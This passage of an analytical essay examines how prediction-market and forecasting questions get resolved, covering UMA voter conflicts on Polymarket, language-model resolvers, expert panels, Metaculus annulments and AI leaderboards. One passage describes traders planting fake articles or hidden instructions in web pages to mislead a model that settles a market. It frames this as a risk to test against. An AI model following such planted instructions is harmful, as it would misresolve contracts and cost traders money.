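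The recount also misses the influence voters have beyond casting their own votes. A voter with 10% of the tokens apparently moved the Trump–Xi price to 96.5 cents by announcing a view, which other voters may then have followed. A large holder could profit without winning the vote by buying shares, announcing support and selling once the price rose. No evidence shows that the Trump–Xi voter did this.

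Polymarket replied to Devor that voters lose part of their stake for "incorrect" votes, which gives them a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever they have bet. But the 0.1% penalty is too small to be a strong reason. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents a token, it would cost a voter with a million tokens about $510, which is little deterrent to someone with $10,000 riding on the result. A dishonest group that wins the vote pays no penalty.

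Polymarket also points out that only about 0.2% of its contracts go to a UMA vote, and that the system spreads authority across many people in public view. The first point is true but doesn't help somebody relying on one of those contracts, which tend to be large and hard to judge. The voting records are indeed more open than anything Kalshi publishes. Journalists could find these conflicts of interest only because the blockchain records are public, and nobody could run the same check on a Kalshi employee.

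The rulings look less corrupt than the process that produced them. Most of the disputed rulings rest on a defensible reading, and only the one on the mineral deal looks plainly wrong on the facts. But a judge with money on a case normally steps aside even if the judgment would have been fair, because outsiders can't check the motive. Polymarket's site calls UMA's voters "an impartial arbiter", but the evidence from 2026 contradicts this. The problem would be worse for a small contract on AI policy, where a modest bet could be a large share of the market and reporters would be unlikely to examine the vote.

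### Stalled reform and a lawsuit

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in March 2026 that the dispute process was "messy" and that improvements were coming. The company and Risk Labs had confirmed in 2025 that they planned to improve or replace it, with help from Eigen Labs, a blockchain company. According to Cross, who cites Bloomberg, Eigen Labs later said that the project was paused and that Polymarket had been focusing on expansion.

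Critics disagree about what should replace the vote. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, thinks Polymarket should make the rulings itself. Others want to remove human judgment. In May 2026, Hyperliquid, a rival exchange, opened outcome markets that settle using automated news feeds run by the computers that maintain its blockchain. Automation would remove some opportunities for self-dealing, but it would not have settled the Strategy case without a rule on whether the sale date or the filing date counted.

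On July 3, 2026, two holders of Yes in the Strategy market, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued in New York state court over the market's resolution. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) lists the defendants as Coplan, chief marketing officer Matthew Modabber, and the two companies that do business as Polymarket, with no UMA voters among them.

The complaint alleges breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract, unjust enrichment, and deceptive practices and false advertising under New York consumer law. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the full $1 for each Yes share, along with other damages and legal fees. According to The Defiant, they also want an injunction.

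The plaintiffs mainly object to the added note. They say the company's filing met the rules as written and that Polymarket changed the terms afterwards. Courts often read ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, which would help the plaintiffs. Polymarket can point to its published practice of adding clarifications and to the token vote that followed, and the court would have to decide whether traders had accepted both when they placed their bets. A ruling on the note could bind Polymarket to its original wording in later disputes without settling whether people may vote on contracts they have bet on. Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant reported the suit in July, and the plaintiffs' claims remained allegations.

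## Language models as resolvers

A language model holds no tokens and places no bets, so it looks like an obvious replacement for voters who do both. It is also cheap, as UMA's experimental bot answers a question for about half a cent. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that Polymarket had listed 2.37 million markets by September 2026. A careful human needs about 13 minutes per question, so checking each of those markets once would take about half a million hours.

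### How a model reaches an answer

A program turns the question into a web search and keeps only pages published before a cutoff date. The model receives those pages and the contract's criteria, then returns Yes or No, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a written explanation. In Tarun Kota's thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, the search returned up to ten pages, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date. The prompt told the models to use their best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous, and they could not answer "can't tell".

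Resolving a question is a different task from forecasting it. A forecaster estimates the chance of something that nobody knows yet, and does well if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A resolver finds out what happened and decides whether it fits the rules, which is closer to fact-checking. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used the same model for both jobs. Working from research done in October 2025, Gemini 3 Pro forecast 1,499 questions with a Brier score of 0.134, where lower is better. Always forecasting 29%, the share of questions that turned out Yes, would have scored 0.207. In January 2026, agents built mainly on that model looked up the answers and got about 95% of them right.

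### Three models on Kalshi's questions

Kota had OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 answer 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that had closed since May 2025, giving all three the same evidence. (The tables in the thesis list the OpenAI model as GPT-4o, so it is unclear which one the study used.) Individually, the models matched Kalshi's answer on 81.2% to 82.4% of the questions. A vote weighted by each model's stated confidence matched it on 83.43%, about twelve questions more than the best single model, a difference that could easily be luck. Always answering No would have matched it on 59%.

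Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If three models were each right 82% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But these three models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from r = 0.529 to r = 0.689, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

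Kota also tested a debate version, in which each model answered, saw the other two models' reasoning, and could then revise its answer. This version matched Kalshi on only about 76% of the questions. Kota attributes this to confident but wrong models persuading the others to abandon right answers, but the thesis's own counts don't support that explanation. Only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two out of 3,567. The debate version was already less accurate before any model had seen another's reasoning. When all three agreed at the outset, they were right 80% of the time in the debate version and 88% in the independent one. Something else in the setup, perhaps the different prompts, must have caused most of the drop. The experiment therefore found no benefit from debate, but it is poor evidence that debate reduces accuracy.

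Accuracy also varied widely by topic. The weighted vote matched Kalshi on 92.9% of sports questions and 79.4% of political ones, but on only 29 of the 50 questions about companies and six of the ten about science and technology. Most questions about AI would belong to one of those last two categories, where the combined result of 35 out of 60 is hardly better than tossing a coin.

All four errors that Kota examines in detail are wrong No answers. In one case, none of the ten pages mentioned that the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models answered No. In another, the question was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,699.99 points during 2025, and the search returned only forecasts written in 2023 and 2024. The models took the lack of reports as evidence that the index had stayed below that level. Companies and victims often have reasons to keep quiet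 about AI incidents, so treating a lack of reports as evidence for No would raise the miss rate, m, on questions about those incidents.

### Disputed markets and a check by a human expert

Wen and colleagues tested five models with web search on a harder set of questions, 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed and since resolved. Each model judged each market three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final ruling on 232 markets (89.58%), with Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 close behind. GPT-4o agreed on 78%, and a version of it built for search agreed on 71%.

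These scores are less impressive than they look. Most disputes on UMA's oracle arise because somebody proposed an answer too early, and such questions are often easy after the event. Fan and colleagues report that 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets resolved No. If disputed markets resolve No at a similar rate, always answering No would nearly match GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues also enforced their cutoff only with a prompt instruction, so a model could have read a news story about the result it was supposed to reach independently.

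Wen and colleagues asked models to predict disputes from the rules alone. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. A platform therefore can't count on a model to pick out troublesome questions and send them to people when the questions are listed. It has to look for signs of difficulty when the answer is due.

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch compared their resolver with a human expert. Their system writes its own questions from news articles and company forecasts, then resolves them months later. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question, and a fourth, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. The expert resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four errors: one false Yes, one false No, and two questions that the system should have annulled. The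 researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9% from this sample, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

The system had an advantage because it chose the questions. It drafted 14,073 and kept about one in nine, after agents that checked the drafts had rejected any that were not "very certainly" resolvable by another agent. Nobody can discard a question that a regulator needs answered just because it might not be resolvable.

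Even on these questions, the resolver had weaknesses that would matter for AI policy. It caught only one of the three questions in the sample that needed annulling, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. It struggled when the answer was in a searchable database, such as the US government's list of sanctioned people, or when a No answer required showing that something obscure had not happened. The choice of model also mattered. On a question about whether a US agency had posted certain grants between two dates, Gemini relied on the web page's "last updated" note, while Opus either looked up archived copies of the page or concluded that it couldn't check.

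All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. Few published tests cover newer models as resolvers. The closest is by Fan and colleagues, who used Composer 2.5, the agent model of the Cursor code editor, to date geopolitical events such as military strikes. The agent searched for the first web report of each of 256 events. When the contracts' deadlines were applied to the dates it found, the results matched Polymarket's ruling on 345 of 351 markets, or 98%. That figure excludes 47 events for which the searches disagreed by more than six hours or failed a check. All the events had happened, so the agent never had to establish that an event had not happened.

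Newer models should make fewer reading errors, but they still can't read a page that the search doesn't return or know which definition to apply when the rules don't give one.

### What the scores measure

Firms that build oracles have also published accuracy figures. In Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, a system built on GPT-4o matched the outcomes of 89.3% of 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket markets, with 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. UMA (2025) reported 78% for its own bot on more than 3,000 markets, and 95% excluding those that resolved as "too early" or 50-50.

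UMA's bot also compares its answers with the market price. This is circular because traders then help decide the outcome they are betting on.

| Test | Questions | Score | A "right" answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota, weighted vote | 1,189 from Kalshi | 83.4% | Kalshi's ruling |
| Wen and colleagues, best model | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | 89.6% | The final ruling after a dispute |
| Chainlink | 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket outcomes | 89.3% | Polymarket's final answer |
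| UMA | Over 3,000 markets, mostly from Polymarket | 78% | The oracle's final answer |
| Fan and colleagues | 351 Polymarket markets on events that happened | 98.3% | Polymarket's final answer |
| Bosse and colleagues | 100 written by the system itself | 96% | One expert's check |

In every row but the last, the score measures agreement with a platform or its voters. Under this scoring, a model's correct answer in March 2025 that Ukraine had not signed a mineral deal would be marked wrong, because UMA's voters had ruled that it had signed one.

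Suppose a model agrees with 90% of a set of rulings, and 95% of the rulings are right. The model's accuracy is then between 85% and 95%. It is 95% if the model disagreed with every wrong ruling, and 85% if it agreed with every wrong ruling. A model and a crowd of voters who read the same headlines will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the model's accuracy is probably closer to 85%.

Comparisons with people have a similar problem. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares the scores from Chainlink and UMA with an accuracy of 98.2% for the humans who propose answers to UMA's oracle. In its own post, UMA describes 98.2% as the share of proposals that nobody disputed, which would include any wrong answers that went unchallenged.

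### Sending doubtful questions to people

A platform could let models settle the easy questions and pass the rest to human judges. Kota tested two signs of difficulty, whether the three models agreed and how confident they were on average, and split the questions at the median confidence of 0.91:

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 97.87% of 563 questions right | 75.42% of 415 |
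| Two against one | 56.52% of 46 | 58.18% of 165 |

If a platform had automatically resolved only the questions on which the models agreed with high confidence, it would have covered 47% of the total, made 12 errors and sent 626 questions to people. Agreement alone is a much weaker filter, because the models were unanimous and wrong on 114 questions, more than half of all the errors a simple majority vote made.

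The 97.87% comes from the same questions that were used to set the confidence threshold, and nobody has yet tested the rule on new ones. It is also an average over the questions that pass, which are probably the easy ones, since the models disagreed on 13% of sports questions and on four of the ten about science and technology. A question about whether a company's model had crossed a danger threshold would be more likely to go to the human judges, and if it did pass, the 97.87% average would be the wrong figure to use for it.

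Agreement between models can also become a less reliable sign of a correct answer when a platform tries to improve its instructions. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), panels of language models judged what an automatic checker could verify in various sets of rules. Adding a decision procedure and worked examples to the prompt made the models agree more often on regulatory text, but moved them away from the correct answer. Rephrasing the instructions changed 6.6% to 16.3% of an individual model's labels. A platform that tuned its prompt until the models stopped disagreeing could lose a warning of errors without correcting them.

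### Fixing the model and the prompt at listing

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* proposes a stricter role for language models. Its author, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in the sector. Whoever lists a contract would record on the blockchain the exact version of the model that will judge it, the exact prompt, and the sources the model may use. Anybody could inspect these before trading, and nobody could change them afterwards.

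This would have prevented the kind of midstream rule change that traders complained about in the Strategy bitcoin market. A model is also harder to bribe than a voter. Another advantage, which Hall doesn't mention, is that anyone can run a fixed resolver as often as they like. Before relying on the price, an official could run it on past incidents with known answers to estimate m and f, or on invented borderline cases to see what it counts as Yes.

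Hall admits that models make mistakes, but argues that a model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders who know the model can allow for its errors. Predictability is enough for traders, but an official using the price would still have to correct it for the model's known errors.

A fixed prompt does not correct bad resolution criteria either. One of Hall's own examples is a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, which relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website did not change until November 13, so traders who had correctly picked November 12 lost. A model told to follow that website would have resolved the contract the same way.

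Traders could plant evidence to mislead a language model that resolves a market. Hall describes a contract on territory in Ukraine that relied on an online map, which somebody allegedly edited to change the outcome. Traders with a stake in the answer could likewise publish a false article or hide instructions to the model in a web page. All three of Kota's models read the same ten pages, so one convincing fake could mislead them all, and their unanimous wrong answer would then be accepted without further review. Kota did not test this. Publishing the model and prompt may also help an attacker, who could privately try different fakes until one works. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, argue that designers should test resolvers against fabricated and conflicting sources and keep trading separate from judging.

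Repeated evidence can also mislead. Chen and colleagues built a simulated market in which paying an AI monitor for each report, instead of for new evidence, filled the record with repeats. The number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run, out of at most 60. Chen and colleagues recommend counting copies of one agent that agree as a single source.

AI companies routinely withdraw old versions of the models they host. The model chosen to judge a contract on whether an AI system will cause a disaster by 2032 could be withdrawn before the contract resolves. The platform would then have to choose a replacement after trading had begun, which the proposal was meant to avoid. It could set a rule for choosing replacements when it lists the contract, or use a model whose weights anyone can download and keep. But the knowledge of a model kept from 2026 would be six years out of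 date by 2032, and it might misclassify a real news report as fiction.

The web search is harder to preserve than the model, and it caused some of the errors in Kota's study. Even a preserved model may give different answers from one run to the next. In Wen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 64% of markets, compared with 96% for Qwen Max. The listing would therefore need to specify how many times to run the model and how to combine the answers.

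**Shared errors.** Hall recommends that platforms converge on a few well-tested combinations of model and prompt so that traders don't have to study a new judge for every contract. Suppose that 200 contracts depend on whether an AI system acted "autonomously", and the default model applies the word whenever a person did nothing more than start the system. Human judges might disagree about such cases, but the model would probably get most of the 200 wrong in the same direction. A trader who discovered how the model applies the word could bet on all of them at once. An official who averages many related forecasts to cancel out errors would not remove this one.

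### When the resolver's maker has a stake

Hall says one advantage of a model is that it has no financial interest in the outcome, but the company that trained it may have a large one. One Kalshi contract paid Yes if Anthropic's model claude-opus-4-6-thinking was the "top-ranked AI model" at a set time. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* excluded the contract because it didn't name a ranking. If a Claude model resolved it, that model would choose the leaderboard that determines whether Anthropic's model ranked first. A Google or OpenAI model would be ruling on a competitor.

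A company could bias its model unintentionally, because it trains the model partly to discuss the company's products and safety record in a certain way. This could affect how the model reads a report that one of those products caused harm. A company that hosts the resolver could also interfere deliberately, because it can change the service behind the resolver and may see the questions as they arrive. Its employees could predict the ruling better than anyone else and trade on that prediction.

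Mixing models from different companies only partly addresses the conflict of interest, because a company's rivals also have a stake in questions about it. In Bosse and colleagues' system, three of the four agents run on a Google model, and the tiebreaker comes from Anthropic, which competes with Google. A platform that excluded the company in question and all its rivals would have few strong models left. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets on how well language models perform, with a language model judging the evidence that traders submit. The conflict could therefore arise in nearly every contract.

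The size of the bias is unknown, but a platform could easily measure it by giving the resolver the same evidence twice, once with the real company names and once with the names swapped, and counting how often the answer changes. A model that rates an incident as serious when a rival's system caused it, but minor when its own developer's system did, would fail this test. The test works best on invented incidents, because a model may recognise a famous one even with the names swapped. For questions that name an AI company, a platform should publish the results before trading opens or leave the ruling to people who have no stake in the industry.

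## Expert panels and forecasting platforms as resolvers

Metaculus doesn't pay forecasters based on how questions resolve, apart from prizes in some tournaments. Its staff can therefore annul a question, leaving it unanswered, without having to divide anyone's stake. Bosse and colleagues put its historical annulment rate at about 8%. The nearest equivalent on Polymarket, an even split between Yes and No, accounts for only about 0.4% of payouts.

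Part of the gap probably comes from subject matter, since Metaculus concentrates on science, technology and geopolitics, where answers are harder to determine than football scores. Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, guesses that fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets are contentious and that AI questions on Metaculus and the play-money site Manifold are "a lot worse".

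### Ambiguous and annulled questions

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve the platform's public questions. Besides Yes and No, they can choose "Ambiguous" or "Annulled", which both leave the question unscored. "Ambiguous" means they can't establish what happened. One question was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some did, and probably more than 100, but the administrators found no clear evidence of the number. "Annulled" means the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. For example, a question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" never defined the word, which researchers use in different ways.

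Forecasts can be distorted when a question might be annulled, which leaves it unscored. Let y be the chance that a question resolves Yes and n the chance that it resolves No, with annulment otherwise. A forecaster who reports r has an expected Brier score of y(1 − r)² + nr², which is lowest, and therefore best, when r = y / (y + n). Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A news report could have proved Yes, but proving No would have taken a huge search. If a question has a 5% chance of resolving Yes and is otherwise annulled, n is zero and the best forecast is 100%.

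Metaculus warns that experienced users would learn to "meta-predict" its rulings. To prevent this, it annuls any question that lacks a clear route to both answers, even if the event happens. This keeps the scoring fair, but an official following the question gets no ruling on an event that did occur. Questions about AI incidents often lack a clear route to "No", because companies can announce an incident more easily than anyone can prove that none occurred.

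Administrators can also replace a resolution source that has closed or made an error, unless the question says otherwise. If a source changes its method substantially, they generally use figures produced by the old method. A forecaster who thinks a ruling is wrong can complain, and the administrators can resolve the question again, though they demand stronger evidence for late complaints. Complaining costs nothing, whereas a challenge on Polymarket requires a bond. But the administrators are reviewing their own decision. (They may not keep the job for long. On a question that Metaculus (2023) posed about when AI will resolve its yes/no questions, forecasters give a 70% chance for 2030.)

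Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) concerned models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training computation. Even if such a model existed, the question could resolve Yes only if a government agency said so. The 31 forecasters put the chance of Yes at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question and did not score the forecast. Anyone who had planned around the 90% did not learn whether it was right.

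Other AI questions also ended without an answer. Metaculus annulled one with 185 forecasters on when an AI program would beat humans at making Metaculus forecasts. Anthony's *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (2018), about a language-understanding contest, resolved Ambiguous, as did Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Metaculus also annulled *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (2021). The last three depended on a particular contest or benchmark. People who read such questions usually want to know what AI can do, but the answer also depends on whether anybody runs the test and publishes the score.

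### A council for four kinds of question

In 2019 a small group called Parallel Forecast set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to deal with this problem. Volunteers with technical knowledge of AI would rule on questions from any forecasting project that asked. The organisers had four kinds of question in mind.

*Counterfactual questions* are about what would happen if someone ran an experiment. The organisers imagined a forecaster in 2000 who predicts that by 2020 an AI system will play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only by playing against itself. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way, which suggests that the forecaster was right about the technology. Yet the prediction fails if nobody builds the Othello player. A council could instead rule on whether, with more than 95% confidence, someone with 2020 technology and a set budget would have succeeded.

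*Similarity questions* compare results from different tests. If researchers switch to a different version of the video game Dota 2, somebody has to judge whether a new system's score matches an older system's. *Definition-of-terms questions* depend on the meaning of phrases such as "hard-coded domain knowledge", which refers to facts that programmers build into a system instead of letting it learn them. *Valuation questions* are about a judge's future opinion, such as how plausible they will find a safety research programme in three years.

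The organisers planned a panel of at least five members from a range of organisations and fields, each with at least a PhD student's background in AI. Members would receive a symbolic payment and meet roughly once a quarter. They would decide by majority vote and add their verdicts to a public dictionary to guide later cases. They would not have to justify their votes, and their discussions could stay confidential.

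The council doesn't seem to have lasted beyond its trial stage. On its request form, it promised to tell applicants within a week whether it could take a case. A council that can decline cases is poorly suited to a question that won't resolve for ten years, because a forecasting project needs to know when it writes the question that someone will be there to judge it.

Metaculus now has its own version, also called Resolution Councils, for questions it thinks could rank in the platform's top 1% by impact. Each question's criteria name a person or group whose decision settles it, and Metaculus can choose a replacement if a member is unavailable. This handles absences better than the 2019 design, although the platform that wrote the question also picks the replacement.

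Because expert time is scarce, a council could judge only a random sample of questions, such as ten out of 100, picked after forecasting closes. Forecasters don't know which ten will count, so they have a reason to take care over all of them. But the other 90 never get a ruling, so this works for gathering opinions but not for questions that a policy depends on.

### When experts forecast a panel's opinion

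The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts. One of its questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

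The two statements are different, as titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed after another user, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the problem. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks there is a 90% chance that most panelists will say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

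The survey instead asked for a share of panelists. In titotal's example, 49 of the panel's 57 members will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 11 will if it isn't. (The post gives 13 in one place, but its totals imply 11.) With a 23% chance of rapid progress, the expected number is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 people, which is 35% of the panel. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving this average. If it had scored them by absolute error, the best answer would have been 11 people, the more likely outcome.

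| What the expert estimates | Best answer for an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| Chance that the panel picks "rapid", if it errs 10% of the time either way | 28% |
| Chance that the panel picks "rapid", if it errs 10% of the time when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't | 36% |
| Share of panelists who pick "rapid", scored by squared error | 35% |
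| Share of panelists who pick "rapid", scored by absolute error | 19% |

The same arithmetic can convert the published forecast back into a probability of rapid progress. If every respondent expected the panel to vote as in titotal's example, an average forecast of 23% of panelists would imply a chance of roughly 6%, or (0.23 − 0.19) / (0.86 − 0.19). If they expected panelists to be more reluctant, with 60% choosing "rapid" when it was true and 5% when it wasn't, the same 23% would imply a chance of 33%.

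Even this conversion assumes that respondents answered the question they were given. The question, including its scenarios, ran to three and a half pages, and one respondent, a skilled forecaster, admitted misreading it. The institute's own report also mixed up the versions, describing the answers in a footnote as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure what the answers mean, which seems right.

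After the criticism, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It had also accepted Bouchard's point that "best match" needed to be stated. Panelists in 2030 have to choose the closest of three scenarios, so even a world with less progress than the slow scenario describes would count as "slow".

Ezra Karger of the institute objected that the error had little effect on the report because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the criticism concerns one question out of 18. But only two to five of the 18 are about AI progress in general, and readers tend to quote figures like this one on their own.

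### Whether forecasters end up predicting the judges

Critics of expert resolution object that forecasters end up thinking about the panel instead of the world. A forecaster who knows that three of five judges dislike the word "autonomous" can forecast No without studying the incident, so the platform collects information about the judges rather than about AI.

The institute replies that a platform has to score forecasters against something. If people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, a direct question about progress would never produce a score, but a vote of the panel can be counted. Karger adds that he trusts the panel more than any one expert. Even a panelist who would call progress "rapid" whatever happens could give an informative forecast of how colleagues will vote.

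titotal's answer is that a single number can't separate the two beliefs. Somebody who gives "rapid" 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it, or may think that the panel votes at random. titotal suggests asking experts directly how likely each scenario is and then, separately, what they expect the panel to say. The direct answer can't be scored, but it tells readers what the expert believes, and the gap between the two answers shows how far the expert trusts the panel.

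How much the objection matters depends on the question. If the panel is deciding whether a published test score passed a threshold, any competent judges will agree, so predicting their decision amounts to predicting the score. When choosing judges, the 2019 council's organisers required that forecasting the event be easier and require fewer resources than forecasting the judges' opinions. A question about "rapid progress" fails that condition because the term's meaning depends on the panelists' opinion. A forecast of that opinion can still be useful to an official who expects to consult the same experts in 2030, but it should be labelled as a forecast of expert opinion.

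A panelist paid a fixed fee gains nothing by voting with the majority, unlike a token holder who votes on a Polymarket dispute. LEAP is a partial exception, because the panelists who will vote in 2030 are also forecasting the result of that vote. In a panel of 57, one member's vote changes the result by less than two percentage points, so voting to make one's own forecast come true would hardly be worthwhile. A likelier problem is that experts who said in 2025 that rapid progress was improbable may be slow to admit it if it happens.

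### How the credit market decides what counts as a default

Finance began using standing panels before AI forecasting did. A credit default swap is a contract that pays its buyer if a company or government defaults on its debts. Whether a default has happened can be as arguable as whether an AI system acted autonomously, since a borrower may pay late or persuade lenders to accept less. Since 2009, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, one for each of five regions, have made these decisions, and their rulings determine payments across the market.

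In the original design, each committee has up to 15 voting members, ten of them banks that deal in the swaps and five of them investment firms. The committee needs 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15, to find that a default has occurred. If neither answer reaches 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers. All three must agree to overturn an answer that at least 60% of the committee backed, but if neither answer had that much support, two of them can decide the question.

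The 80% rule separates easy cases from hard ones without anyone labelling them in advance. If each of 15 members independently has a 95% chance of voting Yes, the committee reaches at least 12 Yes votes, the 80% needed, about 99% of the time. If that chance is only 60%, the committee reaches 80% for either answer in about 9% of cases, and the rest go to the outside reviewers. Under the 2019 AI council's simple majority, five members who each had a 60% chance of voting Yes would rule Yes 68% of the time, and a reader who saw only the verdict could not tell it from a unanimous one. Real members share information and interests, so their votes are less independent than these calculations assume.

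The committees are weak on independence because their members are firms that trade the swaps, and a firm can vote on a question in which it holds a position. UMA voters who bet on the contracts they judge have the same conflict of interest. It helps that the committees include firms on both sides of the market and publish each firm's vote by name, so anyone who knows a firm's position can check whether its votes tend to favour it. UMA's voters, by contrast, are pseudonymous. The defence of the arrangement is that few people outside these firms understand the contracts well enough to judge them. Similarly, few people outside AI companies may understand AI capability tests well enough to judge the results.

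On March 1, 2012, the European committee ruled unanimously that no default had yet occurred in Greece's debt restructuring. On March 9, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders to accept a debt exchange, it ruled unanimously that one had. The facts had changed between the two rulings, and each answered a specific question about specific events, though critics called the first evasive. A panel ruling on an AI incident may likewise have to say "not yet" while an investigation continues.

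In 2024, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body that created the committees, consulted the market on reforms that followed a review by the law firm Linklaters. One idea was to add independent members. The membership and voting figures given here predate any resulting changes.

For AI questions, an independent panel is harder to arrange than a voting rule. A panel of AI experts will include people who work for AI companies, hold their shares or have publicly predicted the outcome. Some AGI questions leave the final decision to a majority vote of the question's author and two experts the author chooses, which gives the author a great deal of influence. Metaculus has possible conflicts too, since one of its founders also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI. This is a reason to have outsiders judge contested questions, though it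 isn't evidence of a biased ruling. An independent evaluator such as METR can supply the measurement, but someone still has to decide whether it satisfies the question's criteria.

Recorded reasons are easier to obtain, and the 2019 council was wrong to make them optional. Metaculus administrators explain some rulings in comments under the question, so forecasters can see which phrase decided the outcome. Written reasons would also serve as precedent for a panel that judges many AI questions. If the panel had explained that an agent acts autonomously when a person chooses only its target, forecasters could apply that rule to the next question instead of guessing at the judges' temperaments.

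A panel also has to exist when the question closes. The determinations committees can promise this because the contracts refer disputes to a standing body, whose member firms need the answers for their own business. The criteria for an AI question with a 2032 deadline need to include a similar commitment and specify who replaces a judge who leaves and who pays the panel in its final year.

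## Resolving questions about AI capabilities

People who write questions about AI capabilities rarely have a standing panel to resolve them, so they usually rely on something that others will publish anyway, such as a leaderboard, a benchmark score, an evaluator's report or a mathematical proof. This makes the questions easier to resolve, but they often differ from what a regulator wanted to know.

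### Leaderboards

The rules of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* left the resolver almost no room for judgment. The resolver was to check Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on June 30, 2026, with the style control setting off, and the company with the highest-ranked model would win. If models shared a rank, the one with the higher score would win, using the unrounded decimals in the site's data if needed. If the scores were also identical, the company first in alphabetical order would win, so Google would beat xAI. If the site was down, the market would stay open until it came back. About 7,400 traders exchanged $5 million in this market.

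The market's rules are well drafted, except that they fall back on "another resolution source", which they don't name, if the leaderboard disappears for good. But we can learn little about AI from the market. Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same prompt and turns their choices into scores on a scale like the one for chess players. Ignoring ties, a model that leads its rival by D points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their contests. With a lead of 10 points, voters prefer the model about 51 times in 100, and with a lead of 50 points, about 57 times. Most people may therefore be unable to tell the "best" model from the runner-up.

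Style control statistically adjusts a ranking for the advantage that long and heavily formatted answers have with voters. Without it, presentation affects the ranking, which makes sense for a forecast of popularity.

A policymaker can learn from this market which company's public chatbot people are likely to prefer, a fair sign of who is ahead commercially. The price is little evidence of whether a model can break into a computer network or run a week-long experiment unaided, because voters don't test those abilities. A model may even lose votes for refusing dangerous requests.

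Kalshi's weekly contracts also use Arena. If a contract on the top AI model names no leaderboard, Kalshi's staff have to choose one, and traders have to guess which. If a model were certain to lead Arena and trail on every other ranking, a Yes price of 60 cents would reflect a 60% chance that the staff choose Arena and would contain no information about the model.

Developers can also influence the ranking. In April 2025 Meta took second place on Arena with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked about thirty places lower. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and tightened their policies. Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena's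 operators disputed parts of the paper.

Developers learn from private testing what voters like, and they also get more chances to score high by luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring version will look about 20 points better than it is, because the highest of 27 random draws is on average about two standard errors above the mean. If Arena counts the test votes, a market that closes within days of the release might resolve before fresh votes correct the score.

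### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so it looks more reliable than a popularity vote. A typical question would be whether any model will score above 90% on a named benchmark by the end of 2027.

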